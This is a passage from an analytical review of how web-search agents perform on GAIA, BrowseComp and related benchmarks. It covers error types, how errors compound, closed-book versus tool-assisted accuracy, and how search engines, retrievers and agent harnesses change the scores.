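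Wang and colleagues describe an agent answering a GAIA question about the fruit in a painting by Janet Fish. The agent found a partial description that mentioned "watermelon, pears, and lemons" and treated it as the full list. When later searches turned up another fruit, the agent should have checked the painting again, but it concluded that the question was mistaken.

Blocked and altered pages are harder to count. Mialon and colleagues checked in 2023 that the owners of the sites they relied on did not ask bots to stay away, but owners can change this later. *SearchAuditor* (2026), which sorts search agents' failures by what happened to the decisive evidence, discards runs in which every candidate page was unreachable, so its failure counts understate this problem. Nine of Starace's runs also ended because a PDF exceeded Anthropic's limit of 100 pages. Another 28 failures, all on the same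 two questions, came from a provider's content filter.

Context overflow used to be a leading cause of failure, as in the ReAct runs, but newer harnesses mostly avoid it. Of the 3,500 runs collected for *SearchAuditor*, 93.9% ended normally with an answer, and the rest ran out of context, reached the turn limit or hit a tool error. Starace recorded 39 failures from overlong prompts, most of them with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, in one harness. Starace responded by deleting the oldest tool results first, which lets a run continue but, on the astronaut question, could delete the caption that identifies Conrad.

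Agents can also stop too early. With o3, Hugging Face's agent answered about 10% of BrowseComp questions without using any tools and gave up on nearly a third. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* found that when screenshot-driven agents using smaller models acted too soon, they had skipped a needed search 10% to 16% of the time.

Wang and colleagues divided each run into stretches with a single purpose and annotated the errors. They found errors in 2.9% of the retrieval stretches, 60.5% of those where the agent decided between candidates and 51.8% of those where it wrote up the answer. The retrieval figure can understate problems with search, because the annotation rules count a failed search as an error only if the agent goes on to rely on a mistaken or unsupported claim. A poor query that never finds the right page can therefore go uncounted at the retrieval stage and show up later as a bad decision.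 The figures do show that agents often commit to claims they haven't established. On GAIA, the first error was more likely than on the other benchmarks to be in processing information the agent had already collected, such as extracting a value or calculating.

Formatting errors come last and are the easiest to prevent. Mialon and colleagues found in 2023 that models at GPT-4's level had little trouble following the answer format. But some agents in *K-BrowseComp* browsed sensibly and never settled on a well-formed final answer, which earns no credit under quasi exact match.

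### How errors multiply, and what checking changes

Suppose each of the seven steps in the astronaut question succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, and that one mistake ruins the answer. The chance of getting everything right is

0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70.

An agent that is right 95% of the time at each step would answer about 70% of seven-step questions correctly, and 36% of 20-step questions. It would need to be right about 99% of the time at each step to answer 93% of seven-step questions correctly, which is roughly the leaderboard record.

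This calculation assumes that the agent never corrects itself. Let p be the chance that a step succeeds and c the chance that the agent notices when it fails. If the agent gets one retry, which also succeeds with probability p, the chance of getting the step right becomes

p + (1 − p) × c × p.

If an agent has a 95% chance of getting each step right on one try (p = 0.95), notices half of its mistakes (c = 0.5) and retries those steps once, each step succeeds 97.4% of the time and all seven succeed 83% of the time. If it notices 80% of its mistakes, all seven succeed 92% of the time. Checking only at the end helps less. An agent that catches half of its wrong final answers and starts again once would be right about 80% of the time, and each restart would repeat all seven steps.

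Some corrections take little work. In another example from the GAIA paper, GPT-4 had to find the color of the object that hides James Bond at the end of *Goldfinger*. It searched for the color of the "object", read a page about the ending, then searched for the color of the parachute and got the answer. On the astronaut question, an agent could check that it has times for all nine members, or use an image model to check which astronaut looks smaller.

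Real errors are not independent, though, and some are harder to notice than others. An error message from a tool makes the failure obvious. Even so, Starace found that agents answered correctly in only 38% to 57% of Level 2 runs with at least one tool error, depending on the harness, compared with 57% to 66% of all Level 2 runs. Part of that gap may exist because harder questions cause more tool errors.

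An agent gets no such warning when it believes something false. In a BrowseComp run that Wang and colleagues examined, the agent had to identify a snooker match from clues about both players. It settled on the 2021 UK Championship final before checking most of the clues. It then used the year the winner turned professional to satisfy a condition about the loser, and kept looking for evidence about the same match until the end. *AgentAtlas* (2026), which proposes ways to grade more than an agent's final result, describes this general pattern as an early, recoverable error that spreads.

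The seven-step calculation is also too strict in one respect, because some mistakes don't prevent a correct answer. Wang and colleagues found at least one error in 97.3% of failed runs, but also in 36.9% of successful ones. An agent may make an unsupported guess that turns out to be correct, or drop a bad lead in time.

Retrying also helps less when the weakness that caused the mistake affects the retry too. A model that misreads the Moon photograph's caption will probably misread it again. A check works better when it uses new evidence, such as the photograph itself.

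## How much of the accuracy comes from search and browsing

An agent that answers the astronaut question correctly may have found every fact on the web, or it may have remembered that Ed White flew only once and looked up just the length of the flight. To estimate what the web contributed, researchers run the same model on the same questions with its tools and again without them. The gain from tools is

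gain = accuracy with tools − closed-book accuracy,

where closed-book accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly with all tools removed.

Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 questions right without tools and 70 with them. The 40-point gain is a net figure. The tools may have added 40 correct answers, or added 50 and spoiled 10 that the model would have got right from memory. Knowledge also makes search more productive, because a model that can guess which page to look for needs fewer queries, and the 40 points count this joint effect entirely as a gain from tools. The gain leaves out cases where tools confirm an answer the model already had, although most users would prefer a checked answer. On GAIA, removing every tool takes away the file reader and the calculator as well as the web, so the gain covers more than search and browsing.

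### The gain in 2023

Mialon and colleagues published the first comparison of this kind on GAIA. It's now history, but it shows how the gain varies with difficulty.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no tools | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, no tools | 13.0% | 5.5% | 0% |
| AutoGPT, choosing its own tools for GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4 with hand-picked plugins | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% |
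| First page of a search engine, read by a person | 7.4% | 0% | 0% |

Plugins raised GPT-4's score by 21 percentage points at Level 1 and 7 at Level 2, but did not raise it at Level 3. Its overall score, weighted by the number of questions at each level, rose from about 4% to about 15%.

Memory plus a single search can't account for the plugin scores. GPT-4's correct closed-book answers and the answers on the search page would together cover only 16.5% of Level 1 questions and 2.6% of Level 2 questions, even if they never overlapped. The rest of the plugin scores must have come from chaining several steps or from the computation and file-reading plugins, which the researchers could also select.

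Tools could also lower accuracy. At Level 2, AutoGPT answered about one of 245 questions correctly, while GPT-4 without tools averaged about six. Accuracy also improved without search, with GPT-4 Turbo scoring 4 points higher than GPT-4 at Level 1.

### What newer models answer from memory

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested recent models without tools on GAIA, BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. Each model had four attempts per question, and pass@4 is the share of questions it got right at least once. Across 24 pairs of model and benchmark, pass@4 ranged from 20.4% to 62.0% and averaged 38.9%. The paper shows its GAIA results only in a chart, but they fall within this range, so every model tested answered at least a fifth of the GAIA questions correctly at least once without tools.

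*SlimSearcher* (2026), which trains web agents to avoid unnecessary searches, reports that many GAIA questions need only the model's own knowledge. Its agent finishes most of them within 20 rounds, with nearly 70% accuracy.

Pass@4 is a generous measure, though. If a model has a chance p of being right on each attempt, independently, the chance that at least one of four attempts is right is

1 − (1 − p)⁴.

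If the model had an 11.6% chance of answering any question correctly on each independent attempt, its pass@4, the share of questions it gets right at least once in four attempts, would be 38.9%, the paper's average. If it instead always answered some questions correctly and always missed the others, its pass@4 would equal its accuracy on one attempt. The average single-attempt accuracy must therefore lie between 11.6% and 38.9%. A normal GAIA score allows one answer per question, so the pass@4 figures overstate how much of that score could come from memory.

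The prompt probably raised the closed-book scores too, because it instructed models to "make your best educated guess" when they were uncertain, and a lucky guess is scored as knowledge. The default prompt for the search runs discouraged such guesses with an instruction to avoid "unsupported speculation".

MiniMax M2.5 had the highest closed-book score on BrowseComp, 44.5%, and gained 28.5 points with tools to reach 73.0%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored only 20.4% closed-book but gained 49.4 points to reach 69.8%. The final scores therefore reveal little about how much each model gained with tools. Settings also differed between models. The researchers had switched off DeepSeek's extended reasoning for the closed-book test, so if it was on during the search runs, part of the 49.4-point gain came from longer reasoning.

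### Search with the useful pages removed

*LiveBrowseComp* also tests what happens when search can't find the answer. It uses *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with a fixed set of documents, built to make search experiments repeatable. Chen's team gave OpenAI's o3 each BrowseComp question with its answer and had it find web pages supporting every clue. Student annotators then spent more than 400 hours checking and repairing the evidence, after which 830 of the 1,266 questions remained. To make the search difficult, the team had GPT-4o split each question into about seven smaller queries, sent these to Google and added the resulting pages as "hard negatives". The collection has 100,195 documents. On average, each question has about six documents with supporting evidence, roughly three of which contain the answer, and 76 hard negatives.

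*LiveBrowseComp* tested six models on a search index with all the supporting documents removed and the rest left in place. All six did worse with search than with no tools (closed-book), and their average pass@4 fell from 26.1% closed-book to 6.2% with search. MiniMax M2.5, the strongest model closed-book, fell from 44.5% to 8.0%, and Kimi K2.6 fell from about a quarter to 2.3%.

The researchers conclude that agents use search mainly to confirm guesses, and lose their way when they find no confirmation. The result fits that reading, but the test has two weaknesses. Chen's team had picked the index's hard negatives for their resemblance to the right pages, so an agent would keep finding plausible evidence for wrong answers, which could mislead even one that searches well. The difference in prompts also matters, because an agent told not to speculate may reasonably give up a hunch when it finds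 no support. Tests with an index of random pages, or with a search tool that returned nothing, would separate these explanations, but the paper reports neither.

The test may still matter for GAIA because some sources have changed or disappeared since 2023. On questions that depend on those sources, an agent whose first guess was right could search and replace it with a close but wrong answer from another page.

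A second piece of evidence is that, in every model tested, more than half of the queries relied on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in anything it had retrieved. The share passed 60% late in the runs. When a search returned supporting evidence, the models used it within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time.

The unused evidence is more worrying than the queries that start from the model's own knowledge, because those queries can be reasonable. On the astronaut question, a well-informed person who remembered who took the Moon photograph would also search for Pete Conrad directly.

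### Questions about recent facts

To keep models from answering from memory, *LiveBrowseComp* uses 335 questions that depend on facts published within the previous 90 days. The facts come from six continuously updated sources covering news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sport and earthquakes. Its team dropped events that had received wide attention, and annotators wrote multi-step questions about the rest. Verifiers then searched for older pages that answered each question and discarded the question if they found one. They also removed any question that one of three independent annotators could solve within 30 minutes.

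Closed-book accuracy was below 2% for every model. With search, the 11 models averaged between 28.0% and 43.2% over four attempts, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The paper describes the drop as roughly 25 to 40 points, but its results show drops of 14 to 36 points, averaging 29. DeepSeek V3.2 had the smallest drop.

If accuracy dropped because models could no longer answer from memory, it should have dropped more for models that knew more of the old answers. The table shows the six models with published closed-book scores on BrowseComp-Plus. The last three columns are averages over four attempts with search.

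| Model | Closed-book pass@4 | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 62.4% | 31.7% | 30.7 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 59.0% | 28.5% | 30.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 60.6% | 30.5% | 30.1 |

The number of questions a model answers from memory is only weakly linked to its drop in accuracy. MiniMax answered about twice as many from memory as the other models, yet its accuracy fell by about the same amount, so remembered answers can't be the whole explanation. General background knowledge, which helps an agent guess where to look, may matter more than the closed-book test shows.

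Another possibility is that the new questions are harder to search for. The researchers checked this with people, who solved 30% of a BrowseComp sample and 31% of a LiveBrowseComp sample in similar amounts of time. That is a good control, but all the agents used one search provider and one page-fetching service, which may cover obscure pages from the past few weeks less well than an ordinary browser does. The researchers list their reliance on a single search provider as a limitation.

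*EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) got similar results with a different method. AI agents wrote 400 English and 400 Chinese questions whose answers depend on events since January 2026. On the English questions, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 46.2% with tools and 9.0% without, the highest scores in both conditions. Most other models scored below 5% without tools. Three models with published BrowseComp scores scored 23 to 28 points lower on the new English questions than on BrowseComp.

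That drop is probably somewhat inflated. The team discarded questions that all six of its screening models, including these three, answered correctly. It also limited each agent to 40 tool calls, while the BrowseComp scores came from the developers' own reports. Human checkers found faults in about 12% of a sample of the new questions. Even so, two teams independently found that search agents lose about 25 points when the facts are new.

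GAIA's questions date from 2023, and newer models were trained on text written well after that. An unknown share of a GAIA score therefore comes from what the model learned in training, not counting any leaked answers. That share probably grows with each generation of models, even if search gets no better.

### Changing the search engine on GAIA

A closed-book test compares tools with no tools. Developers more often have to choose between tools, and for that the useful experiments keep the agent fixed and swap one part. *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025) reports an agent's GAIA scores with three search engines and with their results combined. The percentages correspond to these numbers of correct answers on the 165 validation questions:

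| Search engine | Level 1 (of 53) | Level 2 (of 86) | Level 3 (of 26) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 46 | 67 | 11 | 75.2% |
| DuckDuckGo | 43 | 63 | 11 | 70.9% |
| All three combined | 40 | 63 | 10 | 68.5% |
| Bing | 33 | 55 | 9 | 58.8% |

Switching from Bing to Google produced 27 more correct answers. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points at Level 1, 14 at Level 2 and 8 at Level 3, so the easiest questions benefited most, as they had from plugins in 2023. This may be because a Level 1 question often depends on one lookup, while an agent can fail a Level 3 question in many other ways. Level 3 has only 26 questions, though, so the 8-point gain there amounts to two questions.

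Combining the engines did worse than using Google alone, presumably because poorer results crowded out better ones. *OAgents* (2025) describes an agent that instead chooses between Google, Bing and an archive of old web pages according to the query, for example whether it concerns a past date. JoyAgent's developers suggest that Google came out ahead because the service they used to reach it lets the agent filter by date, place and category. If so, some of the 16-point gap between Google and Bing reflects the search tool's controls more than the quality of the index.

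Accuracy also depends on what the search tool returns. *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers* (2025) tested the OpenHands-Versa agent on the validation set with three commercial search services. It scored 57.0% with Brave, 58.2% with Exa and 64.2% with Tavily. Brave returns raw text from each page, while Exa and Tavily use a language model to write summaries. Tavily also writes an answer to each query from all the results. The summaries often saved the agent from opening a page, which made runs cheaper, but they sometimes contained invented facts. Because Tavily's model processes some of the page text for the agent, the 7-point gap between Tavily and Brave reflects more than how well each service finds pages.

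A 7-point gap could also be partly luck. If the two runs were independent samples of 165 questions, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 11 points. That overstates the noise, because both runs used the same questions, but agents vary from run to run. The OAgents agent scored 66.7% on one attempt and 73.9% when a correct answer on any of three attempts counted, so the outcome on about a dozen questions could change between attempts. Chance might explain the gap between Brave and Tavily, but the gap between Google and Bing is too large for that.

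The answer to a question can depend on which source the agent uses. *OWL* (2025) describes a GAIA question about the first paper by a co-author of a study on pie menus. The annotator opened the study in a Norwegian university's repository and then searched Google for the co-author's name. Google Scholar lists a different paper first, so an agent that uses it will give a reasonable answer that is marked wrong.

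### Adding and simplifying the browser

*AgentOrchestra* (2025) reports how a multi-agent system's GAIA score rose as developers added agents to it. The system started at 36.5%, or 110 of the 301 test questions. An agent that searches widely raised the score to 57.1%, and one that operates a browser raised it to 72.8%, or 219 questions. An agent for analyzing difficult files and images then raised it to 79.1%, and one that writes new tools on demand raised it to 89.0%, or 268 questions. The search and browser agents therefore accounted for 109 of the 158 additional correct answers.

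That split depends on the order in which the parts were added. Later parts could only add to the score on questions the system still got wrong, and might have added more if they had come first. The scores by level are more informative. With search and browsing added, the system correctly answered 78% of the Level 1 and 2 questions but only 47% of those at Level 3. The two agents added later raised the score by 35 points at Level 3 and 13 points on the easier levels, so finding the pages was evidently not enough on the hardest questions.

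An agent that already has a browser can gain a lot from a better one. *Nested Browser-Use Learning for Agentic Information Seeking* (2025) kept the model fixed, using GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and changed two things about the browser. One change cut the set of browser actions to four. The other passed the agent only the parts of a page relevant to its current goal. The scores fit the 103-question text-only subset:

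| Browser | GAIA | Correct, of 103 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.6% | 48 |
| Fewer actions | 55.3% | 57 |
| Relevant parts of pages only | 60.2% | 62 |
| Both changes | 73.8% | 76 |

The two changes gained 9 and 14 questions separately and 28 together. The combined gain is probably larger than the sum because each change leaves the model more attention for other parts of a long run. On XBench, a test of open-ended web search, cutting the actions alone made no difference, but passing on only the relevant parts raised the score from 40% to 61%.

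No comparable test exists for Hugging Face's open agent. According to The Decoder, the team took its text browser and file reader from Microsoft's Magentic-One. Both systems relied mainly on o1, but the Hugging Face agent scored 9 points higher than Magentic-One on GAIA, so the browser is unlikely to explain the gap. Starace's comparison of three harnesses, one with a browser and two with search, doesn't isolate the browser's effect either, because the harnesses differed in many other ways.

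*Exploring Information Seeking Agent Consolidation* (Yan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives indirect evidence about which skill GAIA rewards. It compares three copies of one 30-billion-parameter model, each trained on a different kind of task. On GAIA's text-only subset, the copy trained to read long documents scored 68.9%, the copy trained on web search scored 62.1%, and the copy trained to look things up in a fixed local collection scored 23.3%. On BrowseComp, the web-search copy beat the document-reading copy, 21.0% to 13.5%. This reversal would make sense if GAIA's pages are fairly easy to find and the difficulty is in using them, while BrowseComp's pages are hard to find. However, the top two copies were only seven questions apart on GAIA, and the copies differ in training, not in tools.

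### The same experiment on a fixed collection

BrowseComp-Plus can give a clean measurement of search quality, but GAIA can't, because the live web changes between runs and search companies don't disclose how their engines rank pages. Chen and colleagues gave each model a search tool that returned the first 512 tokens of each of five documents, and compared two ways of ranking documents. BM25, a long-established method, scores documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Qwen3-Embed-8B, a neural model, turns the query and each document into lists of numbers to find documents with a similar meaning.

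| Model | BM25 | Qwen3-Embed-8B | Searches per question (BM25, Qwen3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 0.9, 0.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 10.4, 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 11.2, 10.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% | 7.4, 6.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 21.1% | 34.6% | 26.9, 23.9 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 25.9, 24.0 |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 23.2, 21.7 |

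Replacing BM25 with the neural search method raised every score by 7 to 21 points, and most models also used fewer searches. Switching from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 made a bigger difference, adding 41 points with BM25 and 35 points with the neural method.

GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly when the researchers put all the supporting documents, without distractors, into its prompt. Even Qwen3-32B reached 83.3%. Almost all of GPT-4.1's failures with search came from not finding the evidence or not recognizing it among distractors.

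Finding evidence depends on the model as much as on the search tool. Given the whole question as a single query, BM25 returned an average of 1.2% of the supporting documents in its top five results. GPT-5 retrieved 61.7% with the same BM25 tool, using about 23 searches per question to break up the question and change its queries as it learned more. Qwen3-32B usually searched once or not at all, so a better ranking method had little chance to help it.

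Letting the agent open pages helped too. With a tool that returned a full document, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6% while opening fewer than two documents per question. Qwen3-32B, which rarely used the tool, gained about one point. GPT-4.1's gain is perhaps surprising, because for 86.5% of the questions the answer appeared in the first 512 tokens of at least one document. But those tokens might not include the details that show the answer is right.

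Later work suggests that Chen's team underestimated BM25. In *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research*, Meng, Ou and colleagues (2026) found that the earlier settings didn't adjust properly for document length, which matters in a collection whose documents average nearly 8,000 tokens. They split the documents into 2.8 million passages of at most 250 words, and the small open model GPT-OSS-20B reached 57.2% when it searched these passages with BM25. The agents' queries helped BM25 because they were more like web searches, with keywords and quoted phrases, than like the full questions that many neural methods are trained on.

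Adding a re-ranker, a second model that reads the candidate passages and reorders them, raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy to 68.9%. Chen's team had measured 21.1% for the same model with BM25. Other settings may have changed between the two studies, but most of the 48-point improvement probably comes from the search tool. With the re-ranker, this small model scored almost as high as GPT-5 had with the neural method in the original experiment. Giving the agent a full-document reader no longer helped and slightly lowered accuracy, since passage search can already reach any part of a document.

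*Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) reports a similar result with stronger models. A harness that used better BM25 settings and showed the agent more results raised GPT-5 from 58.3% to 74.6%, slightly above the published score for GPT-5 with the neural method. GPT-5.5 reached 83.1%, also with BM25. GPT-5.2 scored 45.1% with the neural method in another team's system and 70.5% with BM25 in Pi-Serini. The supposedly weaker search method scored 25 points higher because of how the agent searched, managed its context and read the results.

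## How the harness changes the score of the same model

GPT-5.2's 25-point gain in Pi-Serini came from a new harness and better search settings together, and on a benchmark other than GAIA. Measuring the harness's effect on GAIA requires changing only the harness while keeping the model, questions and scoring the same. Starace, an independent researcher, came closest to this in a June 2026 study that ran five models in three harnesses.

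### Planners, executors and raters

The first harness was the single ReAct loop, using the default version from Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework. The other two split the work into roles, all filled by the same model.

In the planner-actor-rater harness, the planner reads the question and writes a short list of next steps, without using tools. The actor follows the list, calls tools and submits an answer. The rater then accepts the answer or sends it back with a reason, and the planner revises the list.

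In the planner-executor harness, the planner writes one detailed plan, again without tools, and restates the required answer format. The executor then starts from a fresh prompt that contains the plan and carries it out with tools. This harness has no rater.

On the astronaut question, a good plan would include the rule to leave out anyone who never flew, so the executor would be less likely to forget it after reading nine biographies. But the planner can't open the NASA page, so if it assumes Alan Bean is the smaller astronaut, it sends the executor to the wrong group. A rater could catch a careless answer such as "See; 0", but Starace's prompts give the rater no way to search, so it has to judge from what the other roles have written. Since it is the same model as the other roles, it may also repeat their mistakes.

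The five models were Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic's large, medium and small models), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The plan gave each model three attempts per harness at each of the 139 Level 1 and Level 2 validation questions, for a total of 6,255 runs. Starace registered the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting data, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

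Of the planned runs, 5,907 finished and 348 did not. All 348 were runs of Claude models, and most failed because of the fault with Anthropic's page-fetching tool, which affected only the two harnesses with planners.

### Accuracy in each harness

The table shows accuracy at Level 2. For the Claude models, the main figures exclude runs that the fault ended, and the figures in brackets include them as wrong answers.

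| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-executor | Best minus worst, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% (69.8%) | 82.4% (65.5%) | 28 (14) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% (62.0%) | 71.0% (59.7%) | 22 (10) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% (42.6%) | 24.5% (22.5%) | 26 (20) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 |

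Starace's main result is that Opus scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner-actor-rater harness, but this 28-point gap is probably too large. The fault that caused runs to be lost occurred mainly in long runs, which tend to be on harder questions, so excluding the lost runs inflates the scores of the two harnesses with planners. Counting them all as wrong would make the scores too low, because some would have succeeded. If half of Opus's 43 lost runs in the planner-actor-rater harness had been correct, it would have scored 78% there, 22 points above ReAct.

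The ranking of the models also depends on the harness. GPT-5.5 did best with ReAct, 21 points ahead of Opus. Opus did best with planner-actor-rater, 6 points ahead of GPT-5.5, although it falls behind if the lost runs count as wrong. Gemini did best with planner-executor. If each model uses its best harness, the three score within 4 points of one another.

At Level 1, the gaps were smaller for most models: 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet, 6 for Gemini, 4 for GPT-5.5 and 3 for Opus, again excluding the runs lost to the fault. Haiku's gap confirmed Starace's first prediction, that the harness would change at least one model's Level 1 score by 10 points or more.

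GPT-5.5's score gaps between harnesses could easily be due to chance. When Starace compared the harnesses two at a time, every confidence interval included zero. Starace treats the Level 2 gap as borderline evidence because its 95% confidence interval, 2 to 13 points, excludes zero. But that gap is the difference between the best and worst of three scores, which can never be negative, so its interval will usually exclude zero even if the harness makes no difference.

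### Do stronger models depend less on the harness?

Starace predicted that stronger models would have smaller gaps because they need less help. A statistical test showed clearly that the effect of the harness differs between models, but not in the predicted way. At Level 1, the gaps shrank as the models got stronger, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. At Level 2, they were 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus, the strongest of the three, had the largest gap. Starace concludes that better models will not necessarily be less sensitive to their harness.

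That conclusion depends heavily on the ReAct results. The ReAct harness gave the model a browser to operate page by page, while the two harnesses with planners had identical tools, a text editor and a search tool run by the model's provider where one was available. Starace had planned to give all three harnesses the same tools but kept Inspect's default set for ReAct. Starace acknowledges that a low ReAct score could therefore come from the single loop, the browser or both.

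At Level 2, the choice between just those two harnesses changed Opus's score by 1 point, Sonnet's by 4 and Haiku's by 26, which is the pattern Starace predicted for the Claude family. GPT-5.5's score changed by 4 points, but Gemini scored 11 points higher with planner-executor, so the evidence doesn't show that strong models are unaffected by the choice. Opus's 28-point gap is almost entirely between ReAct with a browser and the other harnesses. Starace did not run ReAct with the same search tool, which would have shown how much of that gap comes from the loop.

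The same problem affects another prediction, that planner-actor-rater would beat ReAct at Level 2 but not at Level 1. At Level 2 it led by 19 to 28 points for the Claude models, leaving out the lost runs. It led by only 6 points for Gemini and 2 for GPT-5.5, and those differences could be chance. Starace suggests that the gain depends on the model's family rather than its strength. The search tools may matter too, because each provider runs its own. Claude models may have gained more from replacing Inspect's browser with Anthropic's search and page fetching.

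Starace also expected planner-executor to help with questions that come with a document, where the order of operations matters. The results did not support this, but only 16 of the 139 questions were of this kind. Gemini and GPT-5.5 answered all ten of the Level 2 ones correctly with ReAct, so planning could not raise their scores on those.

Planning can hurt a weak model. On the same Level 1 questions, Haiku scored 46% with ReAct but only 23% with planner-executor. A small model probably writes a poor plan and then follows it, since nothing in planner-executor prompts a revision. With planner-actor-rater, which allows revision, Haiku again scored 46%, or 48% without the lost runs.

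Starace also switched off extended reasoning for every model to control costs, although the original design included it. A planning step may partly replace the reasoning a model would otherwise do before acting, so a planner might help less when reasoning is on. Most frontier models now reason by default or choose how much to reason, which seriously limits what the study shows about ordinary use. Leaving out Level 3 also limits the study, because the hardest questions have the most steps to plan.

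### Tool calls, recovery and cost

The harnesses also differed in how much work the agents did. These are averages over the five models at Level 2, per attempt:

| | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 22.0 | 8.8 | 6.4 |
| Output tokens | 4,800 | 3,100 | 2,900 |
| Working time | 151 seconds | 115 seconds | 93 seconds |
| Correct despite a tool error | 38% | 57% | 51% |

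An agent with a browser needs separate calls to load a page, scroll and click, while one request to a provider's search tool can return the text of several pages. The provider may also run steps that don't appear in the logs. The first row therefore doesn't prove that planning saves two-thirds of the work. Only the averages of 8.8 and 6.4 calls come from harnesses with the same tools, and a rater that sends answers back for more work would explain the difference.

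In the last row, which Starace calls recovery, the planner-actor-rater figure is unreliable because Starace averaged the models' rates, and Haiku's rate of 100% comes from a single attempt. Without Haiku, the average is 43%. Pooling all the attempts with a tool error gives 42% for ReAct, 53% for planner-actor-rater and 63% for planner-executor, but about half of those attempts are GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.5 recovered 65%, 66% and 75% of the time, in the same order. The harnesses with planners probably do recover somewhat more often, but there are too few attempts to tell by how much, or whether a rater helps.

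Starace divided the total cost of each combination of model and harness by its number of correct answers. At Level 2, Gemini with planner-executor got 222 of 258 attempts right for $50.79, or 23 cents per correct answer. It was the cheapest combination at both levels and the most accurate at Level 2. GPT-5.5 with planner-executor was the next cheapest, at 29 cents. Sonnet with planner-actor-rater was the most expensive, at $1.20, or 97 cents without the runs that the fault cut off.

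A more accurate harness cost less to run with Gemini but more with Opus. Moving Gemini from ReAct to planner-executor raised its accuracy by 17 points and cut the cost per correct answer from 49 cents to 23 cents. Moving Opus from ReAct to planner-actor-rater produced 36 more correct answers and cost $73 more, or about $2 per additional correct answer, though part of that money was spent on lost runs.

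A model with a lower price per token can also cost more per correct answer. With ReAct at Level 1, Sonnet cost 44 cents per correct answer and Opus cost 24 cents. Opus's tokens cost more, but Sonnet used more tokens and was right less often. These costs are estimates from logs, so small differences between them mean little.

### HAL's two harnesses

Kapoor and colleagues built HAL to make this kind of comparison routine. A developer wraps an agent in one Python function that takes questions and returns answers. HAL then runs each question in its own isolated environment, using hundreds of virtual machines at once if necessary. It records every call to the model, adds up the cost and scores the answers. Because the harness is separate from the benchmark, a developer can run the same harness on several benchmarks or put several models in it without rewriting the test.

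The team carried out 21,730 runs on nine benchmarks for about $40,000. Its leaderboards plot accuracy against cost and mark the agents with the best accuracy for their cost.

Kapoor and colleagues tested two harnesses on GAIA's 165 validation questions. One was HF Open Deep Research, Hugging Face's open research agent, and the other was their own HAL Generalist Agent. They describe the HAL agent as a loop that plans every four steps and can take up to 200 steps, with tools for Google search, web pages, code, files and images. Nine models, counting different reasoning settings separately, have a score in both harnesses.

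| Model | HAL Generalist Agent | HF Open Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high | 64.2% ($122) | 35.8% ($114) |
| o4-mini, low | 58.2% ($73) | 47.9% ($81) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56.4% ($131) | 37.0% ($415) |
| o4-mini, high | 54.5% ($59) | 55.8% ($185) |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.7% ($74) | 50.3% ($110) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 36.4% ($29) | 28.5% ($77) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32.7% ($8) | 19.4% ($19) |
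| DeepSeek R1 | 30.3% ($73) | 24.9% ($143) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30.3% ($273) | 57.6% ($1,686) |

These models were all available by mid-2025, and Princeton has since paused adding new ones, so the table is of little use for judging current models. It still shows how much a harness can change a score.

On GAIA, the generalist harness did better with six of the nine models and was cheaper with eight. On two other benchmarks, CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing scientific results from code) and a small version of SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs), harnesses designed for those tasks usually beat the generalist one. The generalist harness may suit GAIA because the benchmark requires a mix of skills, including searching, reading files and running code.

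Claude 3.7 Sonnet with high reasoning scored 28 points higher in the generalist harness than in Hugging Face's, while Claude Opus 4 without extended reasoning scored 27 points higher in Hugging Face's. Sonnet ranked first of the nine in the generalist harness and Opus tied for last, but in Hugging Face's harness Opus ranked first and Sonnet sixth.

Sonnet's gap between harnesses is probably real, at least in direction. It also appears without extended reasoning, where Sonnet scored 19 points higher in the generalist harness. Both differences are larger than the roughly 11 points that chance could easily produce between two runs of 165 questions.

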